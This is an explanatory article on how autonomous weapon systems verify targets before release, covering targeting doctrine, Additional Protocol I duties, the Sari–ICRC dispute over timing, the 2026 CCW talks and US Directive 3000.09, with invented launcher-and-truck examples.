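# Target verification before weapon release by autonomous systems

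## What has to be known before an autonomous system fires?

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Target verification means establishing that the particular person or object about to be attacked is a lawful and intended target. A soldier aiming a rifle both verifies the target and fires. With an autonomous weapon system, people decide beforehand what kinds of target it may attack, and sensors and software determine later, often far away, whether what is in view is one of them. The subject draws on the law of war, military doctrine and safety engineering. Software engineers use "verification" differently, to mean checking a program against its specification.

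Autonomous weapons have been in use for decades. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against missiles and aircraft, entered service in 1980, according to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study in international law (Sari 2026). Armed forces have mostly used such systems against targets that are military by nature, in places with few civilians. Better sensors and machine learning are now extending their use to more kinds of targets and more places. This makes target verification harder, because a heavy vehicle on a country road could be many things, whereas a fast object diving at a warship is very probably a missile.

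### Kinds of weapon system

The definition of an autonomous weapon system above follows US policy, and other definitions are similar. In a draft text of 5 June 2026, the chair of the United Nations expert group on these weapons describes systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by the human operating them. Sari finds no accepted account of what selecting a target involves. The usual working assumption is that the system only matches what its sensors detect against a target profile, a description that people give it in advance.

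The Israeli-made Harpy is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area and dives into its target. Once launched into a chosen area, it searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of known hostile signatures, and attacks a match without further human confirmation.

A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is meant to engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. The American HARM missile is semi-autonomous when its crew fire it at one specific air-defence radar. HARM and Harpy both home on radar emissions, so the classification depends on whether a person selected that radar before launch. Some missiles lock on to their target only after launch, and Sari notes that such a missile moves towards autonomy when its crew set the seeker to engage any target of a given class within a search area.

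A human-supervised weapon system selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes two modes of the Patriot air-defence missile system, a manual mode in which the operator decides whether to engage and an auto-fire mode in which the system engages without waiting for that decision. Auto-fire with a crew at the console is human supervision. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) distinguishes supervised from semi-autonomous systems by what the operator does when the system presents its planned action. The operator chooses whether to intercede with a supervised system and whether to approve with a semi-autonomous one, so if a distracted operator does nothing, only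 the supervised system fires.

Decision-support software finds, sorts and recommends possible targets, but does not fire on them. Project Maven, a US programme, detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images for human analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-references data to suggest targets, for instance by checking that a flagged telephone number matches a given address. Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguish such software from autonomous weapon systems by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon system that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software leads to an attack only if a person believes the output and acts on it. How much protection that person adds is an empirical question, and Sari warns that some software may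 reduce the operator's role to confirming its recommendations. Blanchard and Bruun add that the two categories blur in practice, since a system such as Patriot can belong to either one depending on its mode.

The limits of the category are disputed. Blanchard and Bruun mention that some people count landmines as autonomous weapon systems. Sari excludes them because a mine reacts to whatever sets it off without comparing it with anything. At the other extreme would be a weapon that did all of its targeting on board, including the research and formal approval that headquarters staff now do. People often cite the Turkish Kargu-2 loitering munition as an example, which a UN panel reported was used in Libya in March 2020 and credited with a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari replies that the panel's account, even taken at face value, does not establish that the weapon did all of this, and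 he considers such a weapon unrealistic for now. In the systems that matter in practice, which fall between these extremes, people choose a category of target and the machine finds the individual target.

### From detection to weapon release

In deliberate targeting, armed forces have time to research a target, approve it and write it into a plan. Dynamic targeting handles targets that turn up too late for that, and it is the closer model for a weapon that searches for its own targets. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (November 2021) divides dynamic targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. According to the US Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), a revised edition published on 1 May 2026 adds requirements on reducing civilian harm and emphasizes that dynamic targeting is a process rather than a type of mission.

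In an invented example, a force sends a loitering munition to find mobile air-defence launchers, which are missile launchers carried on trucks, in an area 10 km by 10 km. The area holds 4 launchers and 200 civilian trucks. The operator has given the munition the area's boundaries and a target profile of the launcher, but has not chosen a particular vehicle, so the munition is an autonomous weapon system. The numbers are also invented.

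Finding means detecting something that might be a target. In the box, the munition's sensors pick up a large warm object on a farm track. At this point, the object is only a candidate for further investigation.

Fixing a candidate means positively identifying it and establishing its position well enough to permit an attack. Positive identification (PID) is the military determination, made before an attack, that the object in view is the approved target. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), Italy specified that PID belongs to this step in dynamic targeting. The vehicle on the track now has coordinates and the label "launcher".

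Tracking means following the target without interruption. If the vehicle drives under trees and the sensors lose it, a large vehicle emerging on the other side may not be the same one. The US Air Force notes that after such a break it may be necessary to repeat the fix step, and possibly the find step.

The fourth step, called "target", can be the longest of the six. Staff choose the effect they want and the weapon to achieve it, check the restrictions that apply, and obtain approval. The restrictions include expected civilian harm, the rules of engagement and the list of places that forces must not strike.

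In the engage step, the attack is carried out. Staff confirm that the target is hostile, order the attack and send the order to the weapon's operator, who has to receive and understand it. Weapon release, the act of firing, dropping or committing a munition to a target, happens in this step, after the confirmation and the order. The last step, assess, uses new sensor data from the scene to estimate what the attack did. NATO's version adds a step called "exploit" between engage and assess.

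This sequence can shorten even without autonomy. According to the US Air Force, when the aircraft that detects a target can also attack it, finding and fixing may happen almost together, and the target and engage steps may need no lengthy approval. An autonomous weapon system goes further. According to Sari, a munition of the Harpy type treats a positive match with its profile as both validation of the target and approval of the attack. Instead of a staff making judgements about this vehicle in the fourth and fifth steps, the munition compares sensor data with a description that people wrote before launch.

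For a loitering munition, launch and weapon release are different events. The munition in the example launches without a target. Release comes when it commits to a dive, and by then the information checked at launch may no longer be true.

### Location, identity, tactical awareness and authority

Four things have to be established before release: where the target is, what it is, what else is happening around it, and whether anyone has given permission to attack it. This grouping is for convenience, but it matches what the US Air Force expects staff to check when they validate a target quickly. They check whether the target is accurately located, how the action will affect other friendly operations, and whether the target is consistent with the rules of engagement and still serves the objective. They also treat the positive identification (PID) decision as crucial to having a valid target.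 In the launcher example, any one of the four conditions can fail while the other three are met.

A munition can identify its target correctly and still hit the wrong place if the target's reported position is wrong. Suppose a munition correctly recognises a launcher near a farmhouse, but at a safe distance from it, and has permission to attack. Smoke then hides the launcher, and the munition dives on stored coordinates that are 60 metres off and hits the house. The distance between a target's reported and actual positions is called target location error.

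The system may also misidentify the object at that position. Suppose the coordinates are exact, nobody is nearby, and the order covers any launcher in the search area, but the vehicle is a civilian truck carrying a folded crane, and its outline fits the profile. The US Air Force distinguishes a target's physical characteristics, which people or sensors can perceive, from its functional characteristics, which describe what it does and which often nobody can observe directly. A profile based on shape or heat covers only physical characteristics, so identifying an object shaped like a launcher as a launcher in enemy service requires an inference.

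Tactical awareness means current knowledge of the other facts that bear on whether to fire: friendly forces, civilians, orders, and the target's present condition. Here the launcher is real, its position is exact and the order covers it, but a bus has pulled up beside it since the munition last scanned the road. An earlier strike may also have wrecked the launcher, in which case the sensors would still match it correctly but the attack would achieve nothing.

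Authority to fire is permission to attack, including any limits on that permission. Suppose a commander has authorised attacks only inside a box on the map, and a real launcher is parked alone in a field 300 metres outside it, precisely located and in plain view. An attack on the launcher would meet every requirement except authority. Authority overlaps with tactical awareness, since a munition that never receives the cancellation of its order is both out of date and without permission. The two are still distinct, because knowing more about its surroundings would not give the munition permission to attack the launcher in the field.

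A crewed aircraft can receive permission by radio for the particular target. The US Air Force prefers to give engagement authority to the command post with the best information, and it allows that authority to be delegated to aircrews with criteria they must meet before weapon release. Authority over some sensitive targets may stay above the joint force commander. An autonomous weapon system needs its permission in advance, as criteria. The US Department of Defense's safety guide provides for this by allowing a weapon to fire with the consent of either a human or a "control entity", which may be software and which applies criteria that an operator has set or checked.

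Extra certainty about one of the four does not make up for missing knowledge about another. A better camera would not have helped with the launcher outside the box. The four also go out of date at different speeds. A parked launcher's location may stay accurate for hours and a moving one's for seconds, while the traffic around it can change between one look and the next. All four have to be true at the moment of release. It is not enough that each was true at some point during the flight. The legal duty to verify targets also applies at the moment of release, although how much of that duty people can fulfill before launch is contested.

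### Inadvertent release and wrong engagement

A weapon can do harm in two different ways when it fires. In an inadvertent release, it fires when nobody intended it to, for example because a stray voltage sets off the munition on its rail or a software fault sends a firing command during maintenance. In a wrong engagement, it attacks a person or object that was not a lawful and intended target. The truck with the crane is an example. A wrong engagement can happen even when every component works as designed. The US Department of Defense's list of example mishaps for unmanned systems has separate entries for inadvertent firing or release and for firing upon unintended targets.

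The word "intended" is hard to apply to an autonomous system's shots, because nobody intends each one as a gunner does. People intend the system to fire whenever its release conditions are met. On this reading, a release is inadvertent if the munition fires when those conditions are not met. If the software registered them as met but the vehicle was a civilian truck, the result is a wrong engagement.

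Ordinary weapons safety developed to prevent inadvertent release, and it has mature remedies, such as pins, interlocks and fuzes that stay inert until the weapon is well clear of its launcher. The Department's rule that crews should load and energise weapons as late as possible is part of this approach, as is its method of sorting a system's possible states into safe and unsafe ones. "Weapons armed", for example, is an unsafe state in storage and a safe one when engaging a target. Such an analysis can catch a munition that arms itself in a depot, but it cannot by itself catch the munition diving at the crane truck, because that munition is armed at the right time and in the right mode.

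Under the guide's design rules, designers should "prevent" unintended release but "minimize the potential" for firing on a friendly or unintended target. The weaker wording suits the second problem, which is harder. Engineers can inspect and exhaustively test an interlock because it concerns the weapon's own circuits, but a wrong engagement depends on the outside world, including trucks that nobody thought of when writing the target profile. The Department's causes for concern include erroneous target discrimination, inadequate situational awareness, and differences between training data and the data a system meets on a real mission, all of which can occur when nothing is broken.

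Blanchard and Bruun divide the usual precautions into limits set before the mission, such as those on target type, duration and area, and supervision during it, with a means of stopping the weapon. The launcher example has limits on area and target type. The box keeps the munition away from vehicles outside it, but 204 vehicles are inside, and 200 of them are civilian. Even with flawless arming circuits, a munition that dived at one of them at random would hit a civilian vehicle about 98 per cent of the time. The system can only improve on that figure by using what it can establish about the vehicle below it.

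## What does the law require to be verified, and when?

A loitering munition that searches for launchers starts its flight with a target profile and a search area, but no specific target. The law of war requires attackers to verify their targets, and lawyers disagree about how much of that duty an attacker can fulfil at launch.

### The treaty rules

The main rule is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), anyone planning an attack or deciding to launch one must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, that it is not a civilian, a civilian object or something under special protection, and that nothing else in the Protocol forbids attacking it. Sari notes that the rule is also customary law, so it binds states that never joined the treaty, such as the United States.

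Article 52(2) sets two conditions for an object to be a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An air-defence launcher meets the first condition by its nature, but a civilian truck meets it only while an army uses it, for instance to carry soldiers to the front.

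After the planning stage, Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the attack would do excessive harm to civilians. A 1973 commentary on the draft Protocol explained that people launching an attack needed their own duty because earlier observations may turn out to be partly wrong and circumstances may have changed profoundly. The duty assumes that somebody can notice the problem. A pilot who sees a bus pull up beside the target can turn away. If a munition has no link to its operator, there may be nobody to notice the bus, and the attack will stop only if the munition can detect the bus and has instructions to break off.

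Article 50(1) requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they doubt that person's status. Article 52(3) requires them to presume that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not contributing to military action if they are in doubt. Read literally, Article 52(3) covers doubt about how someone is using a truck, but not doubt about whether the vehicle on the farm track is a truck at all. In that case, the attacker's general duty to verify applies instead.

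### How much effort, and how much certainty?

The word "feasible" makes this a duty of effort. An early draft required attackers to "ensure" that they had duly identified their objectives as military. According to Sari, the British delegation objected that this implied an unrealistic absolute obligation, and states settled on feasibility instead. When they ratified the Protocol, Britain, Canada, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and other states declared that feasible precautions are those that are practicable or practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military.

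New Zealand's military manual lists questions for a commander: what reconnaissance is available, how complete and reliable the existing information is, and how much risk the force would run by gathering more. A commander with a spare drone overhead therefore has to check more than a commander without one. Danger to a crew, one of the usual reasons for not looking again, doesn't apply to an uncrewed munition, although fuel and enemy fire still limit its ability to make a second pass.

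States differ more over how sure an attacker must be. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commentary on the Protocol, even slight doubt obliges attackers to seek more information. Many lawyers reject this as unrealistic, because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Under the British manual, a target gets the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial", which narrows the presumptions considerably. Norway permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain ask for "reasonable certainty". The United States, which is not bound by the presumptions as treaty rules, requires an honest, good-faith belief that the target is lawful and rules out attacks based on mere speculation.

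These differences would matter to anyone programming a weapon. If the vehicle on the farm track had a 60 per cent chance of being a launcher, an attack would meet Norway's standard, but a French officer would struggle to call that reasonable certainty. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage at stake and the harm a misidentification would cause. That is a sensible reading of the law, but it is hard to apply to a munition, because someone has to set a numerical threshold before launch.

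### Sari's argument about timing

Sari starts from what it means to verify something, which is to establish it by evidence. He divides the duty into four elements:

- **Information gathering** means collecting evidence about the target and the situation around it.
- **Reliability assessment** means judging how far to trust that evidence.
- **Legal characterization** means deciding whether the target, on that evidence, is a military objective that the attacker may lawfully attack.
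- **Individuation** means confirming that the object about to be hit is the one to which all of this relates. In military practice, positive identification (PID) does this job.

Article 57 expressly mentions only legal characterization. Sari infers a requirement of individuation from its wording, because attackers must verify "the objectives to be attacked", which are particular people and things. An attacker may know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or a lorry.

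He finds support in the judgments of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In *Strugar*, on the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls was no defence, and the judges found no credible intelligence that they were. In *Dragomir Milošević*, the appeal judges refused to infer from the character of a zone that attacks there were lawful, and insisted on deciding case by case. The same reasoning applies to a munition assigned a box on a map, because calling the box an enemy deployment area would not make the vehicles in it lawful targets. However, these cases concerned gunners and commanders, so the judges did not have to decide when a machine's user must assess whether a target is lawful.

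The duty to verify also continues over time. The British manual requires staff to keep reviewing target lists as new information arrives. Danish and Norwegian guidance is explicit that putting a target on an approved list does not fulfil the duty. Norway also requires forces to identify a person again after losing sight of them.

Sari concludes that an autonomous weapon system has to do part of the verifying, because the operator cannot fully discharge the duty to verify when activating it. The duty concerns the actual object attacked and lasts until someone or something has identified that object. At activation there is no such object yet, because the system's task is to find one.

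### Two ways of dividing the work

The size of that part depends on the weapon. Sari compares two configurations, one modelled on the Harpy, which hunts for radar emissions, and the other on the SPICE-250, a guided munition made by the Israeli company Rafael that recognises targets by comparing camera images with learned examples. A pilot normally assigns each SPICE-250 a target, which would make it semi-autonomous, but Sari imagines a similar weapon that searches an area for air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown at launch.

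| Element | Harpy type | SPICE-250 type, searching for its own targets |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | People supply a library of hostile radar signals, and the munition detects emissions in its area | People supply the target profiles, and the munition searches the area and detects candidates |
| Reliability assessment | People set the confidence a match needs, and the munition tests each signal against the library | People set the confidence a match needs, and the munition classifies each object by learned features |
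| Legal characterization | People decide before launch that these radars are military objectives | People decide before launch which classes are military objectives |
| Individuation | The munition matches one emitter and strikes | The munition ranks the candidates, tracks its choice and confirms the match before striking |

The machine's task is easier in the Harpy configuration. A hostile radar signal is the feature that defines the target category, so a match applies the operator's legal judgement almost directly. The munition also strikes as soon as it confirms the target and aborts if the radar stops emitting before impact.

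A camera-guided weapon has to rely on proxies, such as outline, that usually indicate a launcher but do not define one. Its verification is only as reliable as the link between those proxies and actual launchers. It also has to track the chosen vehicle until impact, so it can lose the right target after finding it. Sari adds that if a system that learns adjusts its own target profiles or confidence thresholds, it may start to change the legal characterization that people were supposed to have settled.

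The invented launcher munition belongs with the camera-guided type.

### The Red Cross position

The ICRC reaches a different answer about timing in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), where its lawyers argue that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine process. They accept that machines can carry out some technical tasks, but say that deciding whether something is a military objective takes judgement about context that no generalized target profile can capture.

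By definition, nobody intervenes after an autonomous weapon is activated, so people can make their assessments only before activation. The ICRC therefore treats each engagement as an attack that begins at activation, and it points to the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply from emplacement. Other lawyers would date the attack from the moment the system selects a target.

The ICRC requires users to ensure in advance that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the system is active. They must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes after activation. They can do this only if they tightly restrict the weapon's use.

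One of those restrictions would limit autonomous weapon systems to military objectives by nature, such as radars, tanks and warships, whose status seldom changes between activation and strike. The ICRC notes that a merchant ship is unlikely to match a submarine's signature, whereas a utility truck taken over by soldiers may have the same shape as one driven by fleeing civilians. The ICRC would also prohibit systems that target people. A sensor may not distinguish a soldier laying down a weapon to surrender from one about to shoulder it, and a wounded fighter can gain legal protection within seconds.

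Sari rejects the distinction between technical and legal tasks. A munition that senses a vehicle and matches it to a profile at a set confidence level is already gathering information and assessing its reliability, and Article 57 requires both. He also thinks the ICRC must either drop the claim that only people may make legal assessments or accept that no autonomous weapon system could ever be lawful, because nobody can classify a target that the system has not yet found. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept that no such system could be lawful, but the ICRC and most states do not.

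Sari thinks the treaty leaves room for delegation. Article 57 places its duty on those who plan or decide on an attack, but does not prescribe the tools they use. A machine also complies with the presumptions if it holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a reasonable level, because it then does not treat a doubtful object as a military objective. Damian Copeland, another legal scholar, argues instead that "doubt" is something people experience. He regards Article 52(3) as the clearest case for letting a state insist that a person apply the rule or directly control its application.

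Sari argues that, other things being equal, the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets requires commanders to involve people where people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine can. He would permit delegation of all four elements only if the system can verify targets to the required standard and the military benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. One case he has in mind is human checking so slow that the advantage of attacking would disappear.

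### What the operator knows at launch

On Sari's account, the operator of the launcher munition has completed one element at launch by deciding that launchers of this type are military objectives. Two more are partly complete, because staff have intelligence that launchers are operating in the box and have set the confidence required for a match. Individuation has not begun. If the munition later dives at the crane truck, the operator's legal judgement about launchers was correct, and the mistake was applying it to the truck.

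The ICRC would expect the operator to know more before launching. It regards activation as an indiscriminate attack if users could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes, or if they do not know what else might trigger one. On this view, the operator has to know how the munition responds to the 200 trucks. If it examines all 200 and mistakes one truck in a thousand for a launcher, with each mistake independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 18 per cent. An operator who knew that figure could hardly call a strike on a truck unforeseeable. At one mistake in 100,000, the chance falls to about 0.2 per cent.

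Sari's dilemma damages the ICRC's position less than he suggests. He is right that nobody can classify a particular vehicle before the munition finds it, but the ICRC asks for an assurance about everything that could trigger a strike. If the box held the four launchers and no trucks, an operator could give that assurance without needing the munition to tell vehicles apart. With 200 trucks present, the assurance depends on the munition telling trucks from launchers. The lawfulness of the launch then depends on how often the munition is wrong, whether one calls its task verification by the machine, as Sari would, or a technical task, as the ICRC would.

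A wrecked launcher that still matches the profile is a problem for both accounts. The ICRC points out that an object is not a military objective if destroying it no longer offers a definite military advantage. This second half of the definition depends on the condition of the actual object, so legal characterization is not quite complete at launch, even for a target that is military by nature. Sari's table entry for people, "before launch", holds for launchers as a class but not for every launcher.

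### Proportionality needs a target

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Sari argues that nobody can make this comparison without knowing the target's nature, location and surroundings, so the rule applies only once the system has chosen a target. The comparison is different for a launcher in an empty field than for an identical one beside a farmhouse, and the operator does not know which the munition will find when releasing it.

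The same applies to Article 57(3). An attacker who can choose between objectives offering a similar military advantage must attack the one where a strike is likely to endanger civilians least. If the munition detects both launchers, the attacker should choose the one in the field, but a munition that ranks targets by strength of match might dive at the other.

The ICRC agrees that not knowing where and when a strike will occur severely constrains the proportionality assessment, but it still wants the assessment made before activation. Military advantage is also hard to determine in advance, because the value of destroying one of several identical objects changes as the battle develops. Some states add that attackers should weigh the advantage of an attack as a whole, not of its isolated parts, which further complicates the assessment.

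Sari sees three ways to comply after activation. The munition could send its sensor data back to a person who makes the judgement, which slows the attack and requires a working link. The software could make the judgement itself, but he reports near-universal agreement that current AI cannot weigh lives against military advantage. Or the designers could have the munition break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property. This last option is the least technically demanding, but it makes the munition much less useful. It may be enough to protect people in some environments, but property is much harder to avoid, since most launchers in farming country will be near a barn or a parked truck.

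### The UN talks

States have discussed rules for these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has worked from a "rolling text" that its chair revises between sessions. States agreed to its wording only provisionally, and the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December 2025, records that no part has consensus until the whole text does.

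The draft of 5 June 2026 defines autonomous weapons by three verbs, "identify, select, and engage". "Identify" was dropped in May 2025 and restored that December, after some delegations insisted that identification is a distinct phase of targeting. The text does not define the word, and delegates have used it for everything from detecting an object to classifying it in law as a military objective. A proposed definition, which described scanning an area and matching what is found against a target profile, was dropped. Sari would return to "select and engage", with selection understood to include identification. He concedes to critics of the three-verb formula that a system might fall outside the definition if a person merely rubber-stamps its proposals.

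Under subparagraph 1A, a system still counts as autonomous if people have determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but not if the people responsible for the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". The launcher munition meets this definition because its operator supplied only a profile. It is less clear whether it would still do so if the operator ordered it to attack "the four launchers in this box". During debate on the group's later draft report, Nigeria backed the chair's proposal to insert "specific" before "group of targets", according to a UN transcript. That would make it harder to present a whole category of targets as a group that someone has already selected.

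The June text does not settle the dispute over timing. It requires human judgement and control appropriate to the context, but not constant direct control, and it includes "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari notes that this phrase could mean either that a person must answer for the assessment or that a person must make it. In August 2026 the ICRC urged the group to add a ban on systems that target people and a rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature.

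The experts then agreed on elements of a possible instrument without determining its legal status, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). Their report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on 21 November. Campaigners got much less than they wanted from the conference. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

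The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that "develop" was a compromise after some delegations objected to "negotiate". The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the group did not receive a clear negotiating mandate, which 163 states had supported in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

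The decision creates no new restrictions. Until the talks produce some, Article 57 and its customary law equivalent govern the launcher munition, and states can still disagree about whether its operator must finish verifying the target before launch.

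## What do military rules require before release?

Armed forces have their own rules on verifying targets, which bind their members even if lawyers disagree about timing. Rules on positive identification (PID) set how sure the people carrying out an attack must be of the target. Rules on autonomy, which are for engineers and officials, specify what a weapon must be able to do before anyone may field it. The two sets of rules are poorly matched because PID rules are written for a person judging a particular target, whereas autonomy rules apply to a whole type of weapon.

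### Positive identification

Positive identification (PID) must come before the attack, and in dynamic targeting it is part of the fix step. The rules-of-engagement card that US ground forces carried into Iraq in 2003 required PID before any engagement and defined it as a reasonable certainty that the proposed target was a legitimate military target. Soldiers who could not reach that certainty had to ask the next higher commander for a decision. Under this definition, PID covers a target's legal status as well as its appearance. A soldier who recognizes a vehicle as a pickup truck but cannot tell who is using it or for what purpose does not have PID.

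Several kinds of evidence can support the judgement. US joint doctrine on air defence lists visual recognition, electronic emissions, radar techniques that recognise an aircraft without its cooperation, and identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The doctrine treats procedural identification separately because that method relies on where, when and how high an aircraft is flying. IFF is good at recognising friends, but an aircraft that does not answer could be an enemy, an airliner or a friend with a broken transponder. Few ground vehicles carry anything similar, so staff combine drone video, intercepted signals and reports from informants. A munition searching alone usually has only its own sensors and its target profile.

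Under NATO's terminology, identification must be accurate enough for forces to make high-confidence decisions in real time, including decisions to fire.

In 2013 the Obama administration adopted a stricter standard for counter-terrorism strikes outside the United States and outside areas of active hostilities. Officials needed "near certainty" that the intended target was present and that the strike would not kill or injure non-combatants. The second requirement goes well beyond identification. In an ordinary war, the law may permit an attack on a launcher beside an occupied farmhouse if the expected civilian harm is not excessive, but the 2013 rule would have prohibited it. The rule was a policy choice that went beyond the law of war, and later presidents rewrote it. It was also easier to follow where a drone could watch a house for days than it would be for infantry under fire.

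Neither standard sets a numerical probability. Intercepted calls, blurred images and informants' reports do not come with error rates that a staff could combine, and the same situation rarely recurs often enough to check whether "90 per cent sure" was right nine times in ten. What counts as reasonable also depends on the time available and the danger of waiting.

A weapon that finds its own targets still needs a numerical threshold. Suppose, arbitrarily, that reasonable certainty meant that 90 per cent of the munition's matches were launchers, and near certainty 99 per cent. In the box with 4 launchers and 200 civilian trucks, a munition that recognised every launcher and examined each vehicle once could mistake at most about one truck in 450 for a launcher if the threshold were 90 per cent, and about one in 4,950 if it were 99 per cent. With only 20 trucks in the box, one in 45 would be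 good enough for 90 per cent. The accuracy the munition needs therefore depends on the mix of vehicles in the box as well as the percentage a commander chooses.

### Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It does not cover mines, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion appears to apply to decision-support software such as Project Maven, even when a strike depends on its output.

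Above all, the directive requires that the people who command or operate these weapons can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level varies between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one weapon, according to a 2018 government paper cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress. Human judgment means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

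An operator could therefore meet this requirement by studying the box, its traffic and the munition's test record before launch, without seeing the vehicle that the munition attacks. But the directive also requires operators to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, so what people must verify before launch is still disputed.

The directive also requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a system will complete its engagements within a timeframe and area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. A system that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The directive sets no maximum time or area. If the launcher munition had no radio link, it could only end the engagement. It would also have to detect that it had crossed the area's boundary, which it might not do if jamming had corrupted its navigation.

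Testing has to be realistic and include adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. In tests of the launcher munition, opposing crews would drape nets over real launchers and park decoys in the open. The directive requires a senior official to oversee the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but its policy section does not give any. According to the Congressional Research Service, a change to a system's operating state, for example through machine learning, requires new testing.

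Some systems also need senior review. Before formal development, three officials must approve the system: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Approval is needed again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. A substantial change in a weapon's algorithms, intended targets or operating environment can trigger a fresh review. The exemptions depend on how the armed forces intend to use the weapon, as these examples show:

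| Intended use | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| A munition searches a box for launchers and chooses one itself | Yes |
| A munition with no autonomous mode attacks a launcher that its operator has selected | No |
| A supervised gun defends a crewed warship against a sudden missile attack | No |
| A supervised weapon protects a deployed uncrewed vessel against attacking drones | No |
| An autonomous jammer disrupts enemy equipment without lethal or physical force | No |

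Exempt systems still go through ordinary acquisition and testing. The exemptions for supervised defence cover only materiel targets (equipment, not people). They make sense where missiles may arrive faster than a crew can approve each shot, but they have little to do with how well the system recognises its targets. For offensive weapons, the directive, like the UN draft, is ambiguous about target groups. If "the launchers in this box" counted as a "specific target group", the launcher munition could qualify as semi-autonomous and avoid the review.

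The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. A law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

Evidence on how closely the Pentagon follows its own AI policies is limited and not entirely reassuring. The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's strategy for responsible AI, and it provides for monitoring after fielding. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most teams had taken at least initial steps towards following the department's principles. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did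 not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is a small sample. But the unit that helps staff learn the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

### The 2026 order to revise the directive

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025.) The update is meant to make the armed forces adopt AI deliberately and choose systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

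The memorandum does not specify who or what may select a target. Its general policy is to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A munition that loses contact after launch would be hard to reconcile with a strict reading of this definition, but a looser reading would allow monitoring across many missions, with corrections between them. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) says the order to update the directive could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

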